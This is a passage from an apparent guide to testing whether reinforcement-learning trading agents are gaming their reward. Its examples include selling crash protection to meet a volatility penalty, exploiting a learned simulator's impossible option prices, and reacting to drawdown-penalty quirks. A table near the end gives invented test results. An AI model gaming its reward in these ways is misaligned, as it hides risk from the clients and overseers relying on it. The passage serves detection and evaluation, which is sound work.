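Adding the two inequalities gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(L₁ − L₂) ≥ 0, so L₂ can't be larger than L₁. If volatility clearly rises when its penalty weight rises, training has failed to find the best policy for at least one of the weights.

If volatility falls as it should, the other risk measure shows whether the policy has become safer. Suppose an agent can divide its money between the ordinary assets from the section on volatility and a milder crash seller. Each month, the crash seller has a 0.02% chance of losing 90% and otherwise gains 0.5%. The table shows the mix with the highest score at each weight on variance, calculated from the true odds. The last column is for a client with a risk aversion of 4.

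| Weight on variance | Share in crash selling | Monthly volatility | Loss in a crash | Certainty equivalent per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.0% | 0% | 0.32% |
| 0.25 | 51% | 1.6% | 45% | 0.42% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 1.3% | 61% | 0.38% |
| 1 | 76% | 1.2% | 68% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 80% | 1.2% | 72% | 0.18% |

Volatility falls by more than half while the loss in a crash grows from nothing to 72%. When the penalised risk falls and another important risk rises, the policy is probably gaming the penalty. The client benefits from a little crash selling. But the usual formula, half the client's risk aversion, gives a penalty weight of 2, and at that weight the client is worse off than with no penalty.

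The second measure can't come from the same calm price history as the penalty. A policy's loss in a crash scenario depends on the positions it holds, so measuring that loss can reveal a risk that has not yet caused any real losses.

### 4. Log each reward term separately

Logging every reward term at every step, before and after any cap or floor, can help show whether a policy is gaming the reward. It may be if much of its score comes from a bonus, or if its worst losses often hit a floor. Logging also helps when a designer adds terms one at a time, as Saidd did in currency trading, because the total can improve while one term gets worse.

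If the agent trains in a simulator that a neural network has learned from data, profit may need to be split too. *Law-Strength Frontiers and a No-Free-Lunch Result for Law-Seeking Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2025) proposes a way to do this for options. Option prices imply a future volatility for each strike and expiry date, and together these volatilities form a surface. Some surfaces are impossible in a well-functioning market. For example, if a call option cost less than an otherwise identical one that expired sooner, a trader could buy the cheaper option, sell the other and make a riskless profit.

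Zhang's artificial market always obeyed such rules, but the agents trained in a neural network's imitation of it, and the imitation sometimes broke them. An agent could therefore earn profits in training that the original market would never pay. To measure these, Zhang finds the lawful surface closest to the predicted one and calculates the profit again:

profit at predicted prices = profit at the closest lawful prices + "ghost" profit

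Suppose an agent buys an option for 9.90 dollars. The simulator predicts a price of 10.40 for the next day, but the closest lawful price is 10.00. Of the 50 cents of profit, 10 are lawful and 40 are ghost profit. An agent that earns mostly ghost profit is exploiting the simulator. A reviewer can check for false profit from old or estimated prices in a similar way, by recalculating each trade's profit at the next real market price.

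Zhang trained agents with increasing penalties for broken rules and compared them with three simple strategies. One traded at random, one followed trends in volatility and one never traded. The table gives average profit and average rule violation per step, both in thousandths.

| Strategy | Profit | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on profit alone | −2.2 | 7.0 |
| Penalty weight 5 | −20.2 | 6.5 |
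| Penalty weight 10 | −17.5 | 3.7 |
| Penalty weight 20 | −20.4 | 4.0 |
| Penalty weight 40 | −9.2 | 4.7 |
| Random trades | 9.9 | 5.5 |
| Volatility trend | 14.6 | 5.3 |
| Never trades | 19.1 | 5.5 |

Zhang's results are more consistent with agents that failed to learn than with the paper's conclusion that they exploited the simulator's errors and that penalties didn't stop them. An agent that exploited errors in its training simulator should earn more there than one that never trades, yet all the trained agents lost money. Violations also rose when the penalty weight increased from 10 to 40, which can't happen if each policy is optimal for its weight. The paper doesn't report how much of any agent's profit was ghost profit, so its main explanation remains untested.

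The evidence is also limited. Zhang trained each agent only once. For the trained agents, the published shares of steps with small violations are all multiples of 1/49, which suggests that each result rests on only about 49 different steps.

The penalty was also flawed because it depended on the predicted surface and not on the agent's position. An agent with a huge bet on an impossible price received the same penalty as an agent with no bet. In one part of the paper, the network predicts the next surface from past surfaces alone. If the experiment worked that way, the agents couldn't affect the violations, and the penalty couldn't change which policy was best.

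The strategy that never trades makes a profit because it starts with a position that pays an income. Zhang gives a sold option as an example. Even in its worst 5% of steps, the strategy gained 13.9 thousandths on average, much as a seller of crash protection might in calm months. But in a second test with four times the long-term variance, the strategy's profit and the variability of that profit barely changed. A sold option's results would normally vary much more in such a market, so the income looks more like a fixed payment. If the trained agents also received this income, their trades lost even more than the table suggests.

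Zhang's theorems depend heavily on their assumptions. One theorem is that any profit above that of the simple strategies must be ghost profit, which follows almost directly from the assumption that those strategies already earn nearly the highest possible lawful profit. No trained agent earned more than the simple strategies, so this theorem doesn't explain the results. Another is that an agent can't earn clearly more than the simple strategies without doing worse on at least one measure of rule-breaking. Its full proof assumes that extra ghost profit always comes with worse results on such a measure, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The shorter proof in the main text has an inequality backwards.

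### 5. Insert crashes and unfamiliar markets

Waiting for a rare loss to show up in the returns takes far too long. If the loss has a 0.1% chance each month, the chance of seeing it at least once in n months is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. For a 95% chance,

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994 months

or about 250 years. Daily returns don't shorten the wait, because the chance of a crash depends on how much time passes. Five years without a crash rule out, with 95% confidence, only crash probabilities above 4.9% a month.

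Showing that a policy is safe takes even longer. For a client with a risk aversion of 2, the original crash seller is better than ordinary assets only if the chance of a crash is below about 0.032% a month. Confirming a chance that low from returns alone would take about 780 years without a crash. A simulator can produce that many returns quickly, but the simulated returns will include crashes only if the designer has added them.

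Returns alone cannot show tail risk, so a designer has to assess it from the policy's positions and from scenarios. Unlike the investors Foster and Young describe, the designer can see those positions and test them directly.

1. Choose about 100 dates from the test period, including those with the largest positions and those that follow long calm spells.
2. On each date, keep the policy's holdings and replace the next market price with a sudden fall of 10%, 20% or 40%. Recalculate the value of every holding, including options and assets that rarely trade.
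3. Record the loss before the policy can react.
4. Let prices fall for another month while the policy trades, and record the further loss.

The immediate loss exposes positions such as sold insurance, and the later loss exposes habits such as averaging down. A mix of 62.5% shares and 37.5% cash, with a yearly volatility of 10%, loses 12.5% when shares fall by 20%. If a policy with the same volatility loses 40% in the same fall, its volatility greatly understates its risk.

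The reviewer should also run the test on a policy known to sell crash protection. If that policy loses almost nothing in a severe simulated crash, the simulator isn't valuing its positions properly, and the test can't be used to clear any other policy.

The scenarios should also include unfamiliar markets, such as a year in which shares and bonds fall together, or a long decline without the rebounds the agent saw in training. If the policy holds nearly the same portfolio in all of them, it may be relying on the safe-harbor effect, in which one portfolio satisfies every rule. A policy may also do poorly in an unfamiliar market because it hasn't learned to handle those conditions. Gaming is more likely if the training score stays high while the client's certainty equivalent falls.

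Returns can still provide a warning if they are suspiciously steady. The doubt ratio from the section on risk measures, which Brown and colleagues proposed in 2010, has a simple approximation, given by Rácz:

doubt ratio ≈ 1 + 2 × average excess return / variance of returns

An investor who holds the ideal amount of a share fund has a ratio of about one plus twice their risk aversion, so an agent trained for a client with a risk aversion of 4 should have a ratio of about 9. A ratio at the alarm level of 150 would imply a risk aversion of about 75, which is implausible. Smoothed valuations or a hidden risk are more likely.

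But the ratio fails to flag many crash sellers. Lo's imaginary fund, Capital Decimation Partners, had a ratio of about 20 over its eight years, barely above the share index's 17. The ratio can also flag harmless portfolios. One with 5% in the ordinary assets and 95% in cash has a ratio of about 220, because shrinking a position reduces variance faster than return. For the same reason, an agent can roughly halve its ratio by borrowing to double its positions.

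The ratio is most useful for deciding which policies to examine first. *Persistent Doubt* (González, Papageorgiou and Skinner, 2016) found that investors who choose hedge funds by Sharpe ratio also tend to choose funds with persistently doubtful performance. Policies picked for a high Sharpe ratio should therefore be among the first examined.

### 6. Reset the peak or change the episode length

A tester can run the frozen policy twice with the same prices, cash and holdings, changing only the recorded peak. For example, an account of 100,000 dollars could have a peak of 100,000 in one run and 120,000 in the other. A client whose utility depends only on wealth would want the same action in both. If the policy takes more risk with the higher peak, it is responding to the drawdown penalty instead of the client's situation. A client with a real drawdown limit would want less risk with the higher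 peak, because the account is closer to the limit.

If the penalty is on maximum drawdown, a tester can vary the largest drawdown so far and check whether the policy's risk-taking changes. A policy that takes more risk after a larger past drawdown is exploiting the fact that a new drawdown adds no penalty until it exceeds the old maximum.

Another test varies the number of days left in the episode. If the client plans to stay invested after the episode ends, the policy should not take more risk in its last days. A further test runs several episodes in a row without resetting the peak and compares the overall drawdown with the largest one inside any single episode. A large gap means that the resets kept some losses out of the reward.

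These tests should use combinations of wealth, peak wealth and remaining time that could have occurred in training. A neural network's response to an impossible combination may be arbitrary, so it is weak evidence for or against gaming.

### A completed test for an invented policy

The policy in the table and all its results are invented. The policy divides money between a share index fund, cash and sold index puts. Its monthly reward is return minus twice the variance, minus a small penalty on current drawdown. The test period is five years without a crash.

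| Test | Invented result | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Simple alternatives | Scores 0.57% a month, against 0.10% for a 60/40 mix of shares and cash, 0% for cash and −0.01% for the index fund. Its certainty equivalent is also the highest. | No sign of gaming, but the period contains no crash |
| 2. Learning | Finds nearly the best share holding in a small market with a known solution, with similar results from five seeds. | Failure to learn is unlikely |
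| 3. Penalty weight | As the weight rises from 0.5 to 2, monthly volatility falls from 2.1% to 1.2%, but the loss in a 30% market fall rises from 25% to 55%. | Gaming |
| 4. Reward terms | Sold puts bring in 85% of the profit, and the drawdown penalty is zero in 48 of 60 months. | The main risk is probably in the puts |
| 5. Crashes | A sudden 30% fall costs 55% of the account, against 8% for a mix of shares and cash with the same volatility. A known crash seller also fails the test, as it should. | Gaming |
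| 5. Doubt ratio | 84 | Below the alarm level of 150, but far above the expected 9 |
| 6. Peak and episode length | Sells 40% more puts when the recorded peak is 20% higher, but doesn't react to the number of days left. | The drawdown penalty encourages risk after losses |
| Decision | Reject the policy. | Limit the loss in a 30% market fall, remove the drawdown penalty, retrain and repeat the tests |
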